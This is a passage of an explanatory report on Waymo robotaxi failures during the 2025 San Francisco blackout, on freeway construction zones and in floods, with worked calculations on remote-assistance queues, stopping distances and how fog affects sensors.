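Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused problems by stopping. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in front of dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections while drivers swerved around them.

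A dark traffic light alone was within what Waymo had designed its cars to handle. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent a confirmation request before crossing, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages.

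According to the timeline in Waymo's filing with the commission, some traffic lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and told cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed most service the next day.

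Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes when, under the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest, including some that had parked out of the way.

The 1,593 figure is the number of stops, just under two for each robotaxi in the area, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo notes that the count includes stops in ordinary congestion. But a car that drove on after half an hour would count toward the 96 percent the same as one that left after two minutes. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or where they happened, so nobody outside the company and the commission can tell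 how many seriously blocked traffic.

In the city's records, SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 mentioned more than one car. In seven cases, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes, and others got in the way of an ambulance and fire crews. SFMTA considers its count too low because employees were busy with the emergency.

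Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching the company. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, much of it on hold. One employee spent 53 minutes on the hotline.

Waymo has since changed how it detects and handles outages. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark the affected region for the whole fleet. A Waymo manager quoted by Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, said cars there no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize the most urgent problems.

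The change removes many requests, but if a car misjudges an intersection during an outage, an assistant may no longer be there to catch the mistake. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, given how many dark signals the cars crossed without trouble, but Waymo has not published the error rate needed to tell.

### Why fleets fail together

Human drivers in a blackout make different mistakes at different times. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software with the same limits, so if one car can't handle an event, many others probably can't either. They all then depend on the same group of assistants. A stopped car can add to the assistants' workload by holding up the cars behind it, which may then need help too.

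A small example shows how quickly assistants can fall behind. All of its figures are invented. One assistant supports 40 vehicles and takes 30 seconds on average to answer a request, and so can answer *μ* = 120 an hour. On a normal day each vehicle makes one request an hour, for a total of *λ* = 40. In a simple queue with random arrivals and random answer times, the average wait before the assistant starts on a request is:

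wait = *λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)) = 40 / (120 × 80) hours = 15 seconds

Then the power fails, and each moving vehicle makes ten requests an hour. Forty moving vehicles would make 400 requests an hour, more than three times what the assistant can answer. The queue keeps growing until so many vehicles have stopped that few are left to make new requests, so the formula no longer applies.

The assistant still answers 120 requests an hour, as many as 12 moving vehicles make. The group therefore settles at about 12 vehicles moving and 28 stopped, and each stop lasts 28/120 of an hour, or 14 minutes. The group gets close to this point in only about 15 minutes.

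A larger team would not solve the problem if the ratio of vehicles to assistants stayed the same. With 800 vehicles and 20 assistants, about 560 vehicles would be stopped. Sharing assistants works well when requests are independent, because some vehicles need help while others don't, but in a citywide power cut they all need help at once.

The operator could add assistants, but it would need at least four for every 40 vehicles within minutes. It could instead reduce requests, as Waymo has done. If news of the outage cut requests to two an hour per vehicle, the average wait would be one minute. The operator could also withdraw vehicles, but only early on, because a vehicle waiting for an answer can't drive to a depot.

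Waymo's cars probably request help much less than once an hour in normal service, judging by Hubbard's data for California. According to SFCTA, the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles at a city hearing in March 2026, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real numbers.

The fix for dark traffic lights also doesn't cover every event that can affect a whole fleet. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed towing. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

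City agencies had already asked the state in February to require operators to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies. Waymo had told the commission in January that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address. That was reasonable for dark traffic lights, which the company had already worked on. But the city was more concerned about an earthquake, when roads, power and phone networks could all fail together and a much larger fleet might obstruct evacuation routes.

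## Road layout, speed and construction zones

Street layout affects every trip, unlike blackouts and holiday crowds, which are rare. Speed also matters, because a robotaxi that easily handles a situation at 25 miles per hour may not have enough time to react at 65.

### Easy and difficult roads

A regular grid of wide streets suits a driverless car. The streets meet at right angles, so a car waiting at an intersection can usually see far along the cross street. Wide lanes give it room to pass a badly parked van without crossing the center line. If roadworks block one street, the next parallel street probably leads to the same place. The intersections also resemble each other, so software that handles one well is likely to handle hundreds of others.

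Left turns are harder. At a protected left turn, the car has a green arrow while oncoming traffic has a red light. At an unprotected one, the car has to choose a gap in the oncoming traffic. If the turn takes six seconds, an oncoming vehicle covers 67 meters (220 feet) in that time at 25 miles per hour and 121 meters (about 400 feet) at 45. The robotaxi has to detect the vehicle at least that far away and estimate its speed. If the estimate is off by 5 miles per hour, by the end of the turn the vehicle will be 13 meters, or almost three car lengths, from where the software predicted.

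Often the robotaxi can't see that far, because a truck waiting to turn the other way hides the lane behind it. The software can wait for a longer gap, but in heavy traffic one may not come before the light changes. It can also avoid the turn by going straight and making three right turns around a block. This detour works well on a grid but badly where streets curve or end.

A narrow street with parked cars on both sides may have room for only one vehicle at a time. Two human drivers who meet there decide who goes first with a wave, a flash of the headlights or a slight movement forward. A driverless car can't wave, so it has to infer the other driver's intention from how their car moves. Neither car gets through if both yield. If both advance, one must reverse, perhaps with other cars behind it.

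Missing lane markings are a limited problem for a robotaxi, because its map records the lane edges even where the paint has worn away. But human drivers don't have that map, and on a wide street without lines they may form two lanes where the map has one. After repaving, a street may have no lines for days and then get new ones in different places. A car that relies too much on its old map will then drive in the wrong position.

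To merge from a freeway ramp, a car must match the speed of traffic and find a gap before the ramp ends. Hesitating, which is usually safe on a city street, can make this harder. A car that stops at the end of the ramp and then accelerates briskly, at 2.5 meters per second squared, needs almost 12 seconds and about 170 meters to reach 65 miles per hour.

### Stopping distance

When a hazard appears, a car travels some distance before its brakes take effect and then more while it slows down. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the reaction time, *μ* the coefficient of friction between tires and road, and *g* the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. The stopping distance is then:

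*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*)

The second term is the braking distance. A car of mass *m* has kinetic energy ½*mv*², and on a level road its tires can slow it with a force of at most *μmg*. Dividing the energy by the force gives the distance, and the mass cancels out.

The table assumes a reaction time of half a second, with *μ* = 0.7 on a dry road and 0.2 on packed snow.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Total on dry road | Total on packed snow |
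|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6 m | 15 m (48 ft) | 37 m (123 ft) |
| 45 mph | 10 m | 40 m (130 ft) | 113 m (371 ft) |
| 65 mph | 15 m | 76 m (249 ft) | 230 m (754 ft) |

A car going 65 miles per hour is 2.6 times as fast as one going 25, but it needs about five times the distance to stop on a dry road. On packed snow, the faster car needs 230 meters to stop.

The car must recognize a hazard while it still has room to stop. If the software needs an extra second of sensor data to distinguish a fallen ladder from a patch of tar, the car travels another 29 meters at 65 miles per hour, which raises the distance it needs to stop on a dry road to 105 meters.

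Waymo gives the range of its sixth-generation sensors as up to 500 meters, but distant objects appear in less detail. A lidar's pulses spread apart as they travel. If they are a tenth of a degree apart, neighboring pulses are 2.6 centimeters apart at a distance of 15 meters and 13 centimeters apart at 76 meters. A traffic cone 30 centimeters wide would then reflect about 11 pulses across its width at 15 meters but only two at 76 meters. The vertical gaps grow in the same proportion, so the cone returns roughly one twenty-fifth as many points at the longer distance. Radar helps little because plastic reflects radio waves weakly. At freeway speed, the car may therefore have to recognize a cone mainly from its cameras and a few lidar points.

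A freeway also offers few safe places to stop. On a city street, a car that stops in its lane mostly causes inconvenience. On a freeway, a driver approaching the stopped car at 65 miles per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 105 meters to stop. If a truck is between them, that driver may not see the car until the truck changes lanes, when it could be too late to stop.

The shoulder is safer than a traffic lane, but the car may have to cross several lanes to reach it, and some bridges and work zones have no shoulder. A passenger who gets out on the shoulder is also only a few steps from fast traffic. Leaving at the next exit is better, but an exit one mile away is almost a minute's drive, and a car with a serious fault may not be able to drive that long. The car also can't simply wait for advice, because it travels another 290 meters if a remote assistant takes ten seconds to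 respond. A system for freeways therefore needs backups that can keep the car driving safely for some time after a part fails.

### Phoenix and San Francisco

Much of Phoenix is close to the ideal grid. Its main roads run north to south and east to west, about a mile apart, and most are wide and flat. Exceptions include Grand Avenue, which cuts diagonally across the grid and creates six-way intersections. On parts of Seventh Street and Seventh Avenue, the center lane changes direction at rush hour, so the car must use the time of day to determine which way the lane runs.

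San Francisco's two main downtown grids meet at an angle along Market Street, where many intersections have sharp corners and more than four approaches. Streetcars and cable cars share the road in parts of the city, and many residential streets are narrow.

Cars need more distance to stop when driving down steep hills. One block of Filbert Street in San Francisco has a grade of 31.5 percent, so it drops 31.5 feet for every 100 feet of horizontal distance. Gravity pulls a descending car forward, and the slope reduces its tires' grip. On a slope with angle *θ*, the braking distance is *v*²/(2*g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*)), where *v* is the car's speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. On Filbert Street, where *θ* is about 17.5 degrees, a car going 25 miles per hour needs 17 meters to brake on dry pavement, compared with 9 meters on flat ground. A car reaching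 the top of such a hill points upward, and the crest hides the street beyond, so it has to go slowly enough to stop within the short distance it can see.

Phoenix is easier for robotaxis than San Francisco in almost every respect except speed, with fewer difficult situations per mile. Many of its main roads have limits of 40 or 45 miles per hour, compared with 25 on most San Francisco streets. Including reaction distance, a car traveling at 45 on a flat, dry road needs 40 meters to stop, while a car descending Filbert Street at 25 needs about 23. The faster car also has more than three times the kinetic energy, so a mistake in Phoenix can do more damage.

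Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix's suburbs in 2020 but to everyone in San Francisco only in 2024. Permits account for some of that gap, so it is only weak evidence that San Francisco's more difficult streets delayed the service. By September 2026, the Bay Area had more than twice as many Waymo cars as Phoenix, so difficult streets don't necessarily keep an operator out, even if they slow it down. Construction zones are harder to prepare for than hills, because engineers can map a hill and test on it repeatedly, while a construction zone may not have been there the day before.

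### Freeway rides and the first recall

In some ways freeways are simpler than city streets, because they have no traffic lights, oncoming traffic or crosswalks. They are also faster, so a 15-mile trip that takes 36 minutes at an average of 25 miles per hour takes 14 minutes at 65. Before Waymo's cars could use freeways, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained about how long its rides took, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

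In November 2025, Waymo became the first company to offer the American public fully driverless freeway rides, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

Construction zones take away much of what makes a freeway simple. Knutsson notes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* how quickly lanes, cones and signs can change. A lane that the map marks as open may be full of workers that night. American guidance for road crews allows cones along a closed lane to be up to 130 feet apart where the speed limit is 65 mph. A person understands such a row of cones as a barrier, but software that detects only physical obstacles would treat the gaps as wide enough to drive through.

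In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone on April 11, 2026. Five more Waymo cars did the same on April 19. Road crews had planned these closures. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

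On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" near a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which Slade wrote that the car went through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from police. The post is one frightened rider's account. Waymo's filing confirms that cars drove between the cones, but it doesn't describe individual trips.

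Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. On June 8, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, all those capable of driving on freeways without a human.

According to the filing, the defect could occur because the software fails to recognize the construction zone or because it gives too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the car might detect the cones and cross the line anyway. Suppose a truck ahead brakes, and the planner assigns a hypothetical 50 units of expected harm to staying behind it and 10 to moving into the empty lane beyond the cones. The planner would select the closed lane. Better sensors would not correct that decision, because 10 is far too low for a place where people may be working on foot.

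Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that has entered one. At freeway speed, though, the assistants will probably help only after the car has entered the closure.

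Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. In the filing, the company says it began to resume freeway operations on June 25. Holt (2026) reported the return about a month later, on July 29, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Barmann wrote the next day that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days. Waymo may have returned in stages, with passengers or the Bay Area last.

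Waymo had no freeway service in Texas in June, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), but by November it was offering freeway rides in Austin.

### The incidents and order of November 2026

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

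The next day, a Waymo car came up to a traffic break on Interstate 280, just south of San Francisco. Police officers were driving slowly ahead of the traffic to hold it back while someone cleared debris. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes video of the car edging toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating until officers closed the gap. The car then stayed behind them with the other traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

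A traffic break may have no cones, signs or mapped lane closure. A driver has to understand that the patrol cars are driving slowly on purpose and that the empty road ahead of them is off limits. On an ordinary freeway, passing slow vehicles to reach open road is correct. The car seems to have made much the same mistake as the cars in the construction zones, by treating empty road as open to traffic.

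California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway operations took effect on November 11. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, told KQED that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). He said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. The traffic break also contributed to the order.

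The order became public on November 17. After Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets, its cars went back to running mainly on local roads and minor state highways, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Waymo said it was still testing on freeways with safety drivers. KQED describes California's order as covering testing too, so the testing may be happening only in other states.

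On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns how its cars follow hand signals from police at intersections, and Waymo finished updating the software for it on November 6. The other, numbered 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. It has no final remedy yet, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways.

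Rivers found eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 in the recall documents, and three more on November 9. The three cars that entered the Burlingame closure more likely did so on November 5 than on November 9, so the November 9 incidents were probably separate. KQED wrote on November 17 that the cars had entered the closure "last week", which fits November 9 better, but it also placed the traffic break in that week, and the break happened on Friday, November 6.

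It is hard to tell from these numbers how much the June software helped. Waymo's first recall lists 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and the second lists 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The counts are similar, but Waymo had more cars and more freeway markets in the fall, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Without the freeway mileage for each period, nobody can calculate a rate. The two recalls may also cover different kinds of events, since a lane can be closed for reasons other than construction.

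The entries also come in clusters. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on another. If the software mishandles a closure on a busy route, every car that passes may make the same mistake until someone notices. The number of mishandled closures might therefore be a better measure than the number of cars, but the June filing doesn't give it. If Waymo can detect the first entry within minutes, it can limit further entries by directing the rest of the fleet away from that stretch of road.

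### Was the construction zone outside the ODD?

A Waymo car that enters a closed freeway lane has failed within its ODD if the ODD included the open road just before the closure, with its signs, cones and merging traffic. Waymo might argue that the car left its ODD when it entered the lane, because the ODD includes only open freeway lanes. But a human driver who enters a closed lane has broken a traffic rule, and we would not say that the driver was outside the conditions he or she could handle.

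Public documents suggest that Waymo's approval in California covered freeways at all posted speeds, but none of them settles the matter. The map published by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) shows only the approved area. Villpress' *Waymo Wins Major Approval to Expand Driverless Services Across California*, a less reliable source, reports that the DMV's November 2025 approval did include freeways at all posted speeds.

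The first recall is better evidence. NHTSA (2026) lists the faulty component as self-driving software in its letter acknowledging the recall. Waymo described the defect as a failure to recognize construction zones or give them enough priority, and then changed the software to do both. If Waymo had considered freeways with roadworks outside its ODD, it would more likely have described the problem as cars driving where they should not have been. The Bay Area entries therefore look like failures inside the ODD.

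The Phoenix entries are less clear. The cars missed the signs, but the closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have learned of them beforehand and routed its cars away from the ramps. Better information from road agencies would help in such cases. California has begun to do something similar for emergencies. Under rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars may not enter an area that officials have closed to them during an incident. An electronic list of roadworks could work the same way, but crews start early, finish late and move cones overnight, so the car would still have to recognize closures that aren't on the list.

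No list would include traffic breaks, because police can start one on any freeway at any time. An ODD that excluded them would in practice have to exclude freeways. The car could follow a simple rule to wait behind any police car that is holding back traffic, without understanding everything the officers are doing. The difficult part is recognizing that a police car is holding back traffic.

The DMV and Waymo disagree about how serious the incidents were. The DMV emphasizes that they put workers at risk and kept happening after Waymo made corrections. Potter reports that Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents". In Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company attributes the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances and says nobody reported a collision or injury.

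Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence of safety. If one entry in ten led to a collision, a run of 11 without any would still happen about 31 percent of the time (0.9¹¹), even if the entries were independent. Waymo's broader safety record doesn't add much evidence, because most of its driving has been on ordinary streets, with different hazards and lower speeds. Waymo is right, though, that entries are few compared with the number of freeway trips it must have made, so the risk to any one passenger may have been small. The DMV was more concerned with the workers, who had not chosen to take a robotaxi and who depend on every passing car to stay outside the cones.

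The DMV's response also makes sense in terms of the ODD. A ban from construction zones alone would have been narrower, but a car can't obey it if it doesn't recognize the zone. Potter reports that Waymo must show its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways before the DMV lifts the restriction, and the agency has given no date. NHTSA recorded in the June filing, before the new software was ready, that newly built cars would use Waymo's "latest scope of operation", which at the time left out driverless freeway trips. Waymo is relying on the same measure again while it develops a remedy for the November recall.

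## Rain, flooding, fog and snow

A storm can change road conditions across a whole city within an hour. American robotaxis started in Phoenix, which gets almost no snow and only about 7 inches of rain a year, compared with about 67 in Miami. Waymo writes in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it is still extending the system to snowier weather.

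### How weather affects each sensor

Water in the air scatters the light that cameras and lidar depend on, and the size of the drops matters more than the amount of water. If a cubic meter of air holds a volume *W* of water in drops of diameter *D*, the air scatters light at a rate of about *a* = 3*W*/*D* per meter. For the same amount of water, halving the diameter makes eight times as many drops, each with a quarter of the cross-section, so they scatter twice as much light.

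Heavy rain may hold one gram of water per cubic meter in drops 2 millimeters wide, which gives a scattering coefficient *a* of 0.0015 per meter. Fog may hold only a tenth as much water, but in droplets a hundredth of a millimeter wide, which gives an *a* of 0.03 per meter. The fog therefore scatters light 20 times as strongly. A person can see roughly 3/*a* meters, which is 2 kilometers in this rain and 100 meters in this fog.

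Fog weakens lidar light on the way out and again on the way back, so the share that survives the round trip to an object at distance *d* is *e*^(−2*ad*). For an object 50 meters away in this fog, that is 5 percent. The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, even in clear air. If a lidar can just detect a dark object 200 meters away on a clear day, its range in fog is the distance at which *e*^(−2*ad*)/*d*² = 1/200². The table gives this range and the highest speed at which a car could stop within it on a wet road, assuming a half-second reaction and a friction coefficient of 0.5.

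| Visibility in fog | Lidar range | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 106 m | 66 mph |
| 200 m | 70 m | 53 mph |
| 100 m | 48 m | 43 mph |
| 50 m | 31 m | 33 mph |

Measurements suggest that the formula is about right in thick fog. In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2018), Mario Bijelic, Tobias Gruber and Werner Ritter tested four automotive lidars in a fog chamber. With visibility below about 40 meters, the lidars' range was about 25 meters, close to the formula's 27. Lidars have improved since 2018, but a stronger laser helps little because the loss grows exponentially with distance. Doubling the power in that fog would add about 3 meters of range.

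Some of the scattered light returns to the sensor and produces false echoes. Fog can appear as a cloud of points close to the car, and falling snow as specks all around it. Software can delete isolated points that are gone by the next scan, but a strict filter might also delete a thin real object, such as a chain across a driveway. The spray behind a truck is harder to filter out because it is dense and moves with the traffic.

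Radar works much better in fog. A 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimeters, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so its waves pass through fog almost undisturbed. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and absorb and scatter some of the signal. In heavy rain, an echo from 100 meters away loses roughly 40 percent of its strength. But radar echoes weaken so steeply with distance that this loss shortens the range by only about a tenth. Radar's low resolution is a bigger limitation, since in thick fog the car may detect something ahead without being able to identify it.

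Cameras have trouble with wet roads as well as with the rain itself. Road paint contains glass beads that reflect headlight beams back toward the car, and a film of water stops them from working, so lane lines can become invisible on a wet night. The same water reflects the headlights of oncoming cars as long streaks of glare. Fresh snow reflects most sunlight, and a camera that adjusts to the brightness may leave a person in the shade too dark to make out.

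Dirt, slush and ice on the sensors are a more general danger, because a layer of frozen slush can cover a car's front cameras, lidar and radar at the same time.

Snow on the ground also makes it harder for the car to match the street to its map. It hides lane lines, curbs and stop lines. Plows pile it into banks that change the street's outline, so the car has to locate itself by things that still look the same, such as buildings and poles. The banks can also take up half a lane, and pedestrians walk in the road when the sidewalk is blocked. Human drivers follow the tracks of the car in front, which may be far from the painted lanes, so a robotaxi that kept to its mapped lane could be driving where nobody else expects a car.

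### Why standing water is a separate problem

A limit on rainfall in the ODD doesn't keep a car out of floods, because a car that has driven safely through heavy rain can still meet a flooded underpass after the rain has stopped. Flooding depends on drains, slopes and tides as well as rain, so one block can be under water while the next is only wet, and the map shows both as open road.

The depth is also hard to measure. A lidar pulse from a sensor 2 meters above the road hits water 30 meters ahead at an angle of less than 4 degrees. If the surface is calm, it reflects about two-thirds of the light away from the car, so the flood may appear in the lidar data as little more than a gap. A camera records a reflection of the sky or, if the water is muddy, a brown surface that looks the same at any depth.

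A small increase in water depth can greatly reduce a car's grip. An electric car weighing 2,200 kilograms might have a flat underside of 8 square meters, 15 centimeters above the road. In water 30 centimeters (a foot) deep, its body displaces 1.2 cubic meters, and the buoyancy supports 1,200 kilograms of the car's weight. The tires then carry less than half their usual load and lose more than half their grip, so a current can push the car sideways. At about 43 centimeters (17 inches), the car floats until water leaks in.

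Software could estimate the depth indirectly. Still water is level, so if its edge is at a point that the map shows as 60 centimeters above the bottom of an underpass, the water at the bottom is 60 centimeters deep. This requires precise road heights and a clear view of the water's edge. Software could also watch other cars, because if a sedan drives through with its wheels mostly visible, the water along its path is shallow.

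### San Antonio and Atlanta, spring 2026

On April 20, 2026, floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into Salado Creek in San Antonio. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that nobody was hurt. The car had been on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

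The sensors had therefore worked well enough, and the error was in how the car responded. Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways" without explaining why. One possible reason is that a car going 40 miles per hour on a wet road needs about 41 meters to stop, so it has to judge the water's depth from farther away than a slower car on a side street would.

Waymo restricted its operations the same day. On April 24 its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the "approved scope of operation", and thus the ODD, excluding more of the conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Those conditions had been inside the approved scope until then, so this was a failure within the ODD. Waymo had not yet developed a final remedy, and in a letter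 dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report.

Weather restrictions work only if the operator knows what is coming. Waymo could have known in San Antonio, where two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, both tagged as a "considerable" threat, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. It had less notice in Atlanta a month later, when an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street on May 20 and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. It said that only one car needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid."

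One of the delayed passengers was Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper. Her normal 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and her car got stuck three times. The first time, it drove into a flooded church parking lot while pulling over for safety. About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, and stopped for five to ten minutes before driving out. The third time, it came to a flooded stretch of road under a bridge. Traffic was getting through in the left lane, but the car took the right lane, where the water was deeper.

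This was only one ride, but it shows several weaknesses. In the parking lot, the fallback itself took the car into the water, which shows that software that looks for a safe place to stop also has to recognize floods. Under the bridge, the car didn't use the clue that other vehicles provided. Knudsen also said that a customer service agent had to reverse the car out twice, once "manually", although Waymo's remote staff are supposed to advise its cars, not drive them. A passenger can't easily tell whether an agent is steering or only suggesting a path, so her account doesn't establish which happened.

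According to the recall filing, Waymo had tightened the limits on when and where its cars drove but had not yet given them a new way to handle deep water. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* was therefore not quite accurate in concluding that Waymo's "software patch" had failed. In Atlanta, the limits proved too weak against a sudden storm. Tolomia (2026), in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides*, reported that the company was now working on its detection of flooded roads. Waymo did not answer the AJC's question about what a car would do if the water came from a source no forecast would include, such as a broken main.

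By May 21, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without it since late April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* reported that Nashville had become the sixth. By then, San Antonio's pause had lasted about a month, far longer than the flooding there.

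### The Bay Area in November 2026

*Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) reported that Waymo had previously paused its service in the city on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning. Eleven months later, Waymo paused service after cars were already stuck.

A line of violent squalls crossed the Bay Area on the morning of November 18, 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it had not stopped service, according to *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), an unsigned report from Focal News, a little-known outlet.

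At about 10:20, water was spouting from manholes at Oak and Cole Streets, beside the Golden Gate Park Panhandle, and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other vehicles could still use. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, wrote that the car had blocked the shallowest of the flooded lanes. More than one Waymo car had apparently stalled on the street. Another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* in The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents.

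At the same hour, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo car between North Beach and Mission Bay, a trip of about three miles. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach customer support, he guessed because too many people were calling. If he was right, the storm had overloaded Waymo's staff much as the power cut of December 2025 did.

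Shortly after 11, riders saw a notice in the app that read, "We've paused for now due to weather." The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay and lasted for the rest of the day.

Human drivers also had trouble. Firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at about 10:35, and the water reached about three feet in part of the Mission District. San Francisco's airport held flights on the ground until noon. Nobody has reported that a Waymo car floated away or that a passenger was hurt. On Oak Street and in Frazer's case, the cars stopped short of the water, as the San Antonio car should have done.

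A robotaxi that stops for every flooded lane will block streets that other vehicles could use, perhaps including an ambulance, but one that drives into deep water may be swept away. If the software can't tell 10 centimeters of water from 40, its makers have to choose which mistake it will make more often. Stopping too often is the better mistake, but only more accurate depth estimates would reduce both.

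Four days after the storm, Waymo announced another pause, this time in advance. It would stop Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, the start of Thanksgiving week. Waymo cited "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of very moist air that can bring days of heavy rain. King tides, the highest tides of the year, make floods worse because storm drains can't empty into the bay when its water is too high.

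City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and Mayor Daniel Lurie thanked Waymo for suspending service. But in the same message, he advised residents to do their errands and holiday travel on Monday, before the worst of the weather, and Waymo's cars were off the road that day. The company had some reason for caution, since forecasters expected tidal flooding from Monday on, with the tides peaking on Tuesday and Wednesday. Still, a service with finer control over its operating limits might have run for part of Monday.

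### Snow and winter service

The evidence on how Waymo's cars handle snow comes mainly from the company's own October 2025 account. By then its cars had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The company also practiced handling loss of traction on closed tracks and simulated rare events, such as the snowstorm that hit New Orleans in early 2025.

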